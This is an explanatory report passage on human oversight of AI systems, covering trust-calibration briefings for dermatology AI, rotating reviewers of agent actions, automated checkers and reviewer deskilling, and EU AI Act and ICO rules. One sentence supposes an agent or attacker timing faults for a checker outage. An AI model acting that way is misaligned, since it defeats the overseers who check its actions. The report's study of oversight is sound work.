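The simplest way to influence a judgment is to warn people in advance. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the UK, who did not need medical training to take part. Each participant saw an AI's assessments of 15 photographs of skin lesions, with a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. For each case, they rated their trust and estimated the assessment's accuracy.

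All participants learned how the system worked and how accurate it was overall, then got one of five briefings at random. The first had no examples, the second showed confident assessments, the third showed unconfident ones, and the fourth showed one of each. The fifth also showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's answer a great deal, even though the lesion was the same.

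Only this last briefing reliably changed the case-by-case judgments, and only compared with the briefing that had no examples. It had no lasting effect on answers to a general questionnaire about trust once the researchers accounted for differences between the groups. Whether the examples showed the AI at its best or its worst made no detectable difference.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than the briefing. They assigned each person one of five sets of cases, which differed in how well the AI did. The set explained 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the AI's measured performance, and the briefing added about 3 points. But part of this difference is built into the measure. Even if everyone ignored the cases and answered 70%, they would be 10 points too low on a set where the AI got 80% right and 10 points too high on one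 where it got 60% right. For the trust ratings themselves, the set explained about 6% of the variation and the briefing added about 5 points.

The researchers also found no evidence that judgments became more accurate over the 15 cases. This is weak evidence that experience doesn't help, since their statistical models of the change over time didn't fit reliably and participants didn't receive the correct diagnoses. The experiments with chatbot advisers suggest that participants would have learned more with feedback.

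A briefing takes only a few minutes, so even a small benefit may make it worthwhile. But it can cover only limits that are already known, and the AI's next update may make it wrong. It can also make people too wary. In the experiment by He and colleagues, an exercise that revealed an AI's weaknesses made people use it less, but no more appropriately. Testing people with a few planted errors before and after a briefing would show whether it had made them better at catching errors or just more suspicious.

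### Rotating reviewers

At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners spent about 20 minutes at the X-ray machine before moving to another position. A company could similarly rotate the people who approve an agent's actions, moving them to other work after a set time or number of prompts. The airport data don't show how much rotation helps, because every screener rotated.

How much a procedure would help with AI depends on why reviewers stop noticing problems. Rest should help a tired reviewer. Planted errors are more promising for a reviewer who has learned to expect safe prompts, because they give the reviewer a reason to expect problems.

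Bringing in a different person deals with both causes, but the newcomer doesn't know the project. An experienced reviewer may recognise at once that a harmless-looking file is the only copy of a customer's data. One compromise is to keep the experienced reviewer and have a newcomer check a random sample of the same actions. Their disagreements would show what each tends to miss. However, two people have to review each sampled action, and the organisation learns about rare errors slowly.

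### Handing the checks to software

Software doesn't get bored, and different programs may miss different errors. In the test with 100 planted errors, the best single AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, however. Finding those 93 errors would be a great help if the systems issued a hundred warnings, but if they issued ten thousand, people would have many more prompts to approve by reflex.

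People who leave the checking to software also lose practice. Gan and Gan simulated an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for, weighing its cost against the harm from missed errors. People's skill adds less while the software works well, so the better the software, the less practice the organisation buys:

| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails |
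|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Middle | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Best | 99.3% | 21.5% |

The organisation is acting reasonably, since over a long simulated history it misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the weakest. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3% with the best and 23.0% with the weakest. The long-run averages assume that errors are no more common when the checker is down. An agent or attacker that waited for an outage would break that assumption, as would an update that disabled the checker and introduced faults at the same time.

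These figures come from assumptions rather than measurements, but doctors may have experienced something similar. Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. After hospitals introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas, the share of procedures in which doctors working without AI found them fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so different patients or less effort could explain some of the drop.

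Retraining people after the software fails takes time. If reviewers lose a tenth of their skill each month without practice, and new training takes four months to start helping, they must begin at about 1.37 times the required level (1/0.9³) to avoid falling below it before then. Other industries prevent the loss with regular practice. To keep an active licence, a US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter. Anyone who falls short must do 40 hours under supervision before working alone again.

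An AI company could similarly require each reviewer to check a minimum number of transcripts without automated help and to pass a regular test with planted errors, although unaided checking is slower. During an outage, the company could tell reviewers to be more suspicious. In the simulation with the best checker, allowing false alarms on 20% of sound items instead of 5% raised the initial catch rate from 21.5% to 50.6% without any increase in skill. If the work can wait, pausing the agents would be safer still.

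### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight. The rule will require providers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand a system's capacities and limitations and to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Overseers must also be able to override the system and stop it. The rule will not require anyone to measure over-reliance. The law defines high risk mainly by use, such as hiring or credit assessment, so the rule probably doesn't cover an ordinary coding agent.

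The rule doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, set the start date at 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The date for stand-alone systems had been 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Systems already in use when the rule takes effect are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The same law also weakened companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so they now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

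Awareness is also hard to inspect, because an overseer who can describe automation bias may still approve a dangerous command. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds the awareness requirement difficult to enforce and criticises its focus on providers, since over-reliance also depends on the system's design and the setting in which people use it. Another article of the Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign competent, trained people to oversee it but, as Gan and Gan point out, doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

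Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. If two reviewers each independently caught 14% of errors, together they would catch 26%. They would catch fewer if they tended to miss the same errors, or if each relied on the other to look closely.

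British guidance comes closer to measuring what reviewers do. The ICO expects organisations to keep logs, train reviewers and give them a manageable caseload. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to see whether its reviewers disagree with the AI. This is a form of planted error, but the regulator lists it only as an option to consider.
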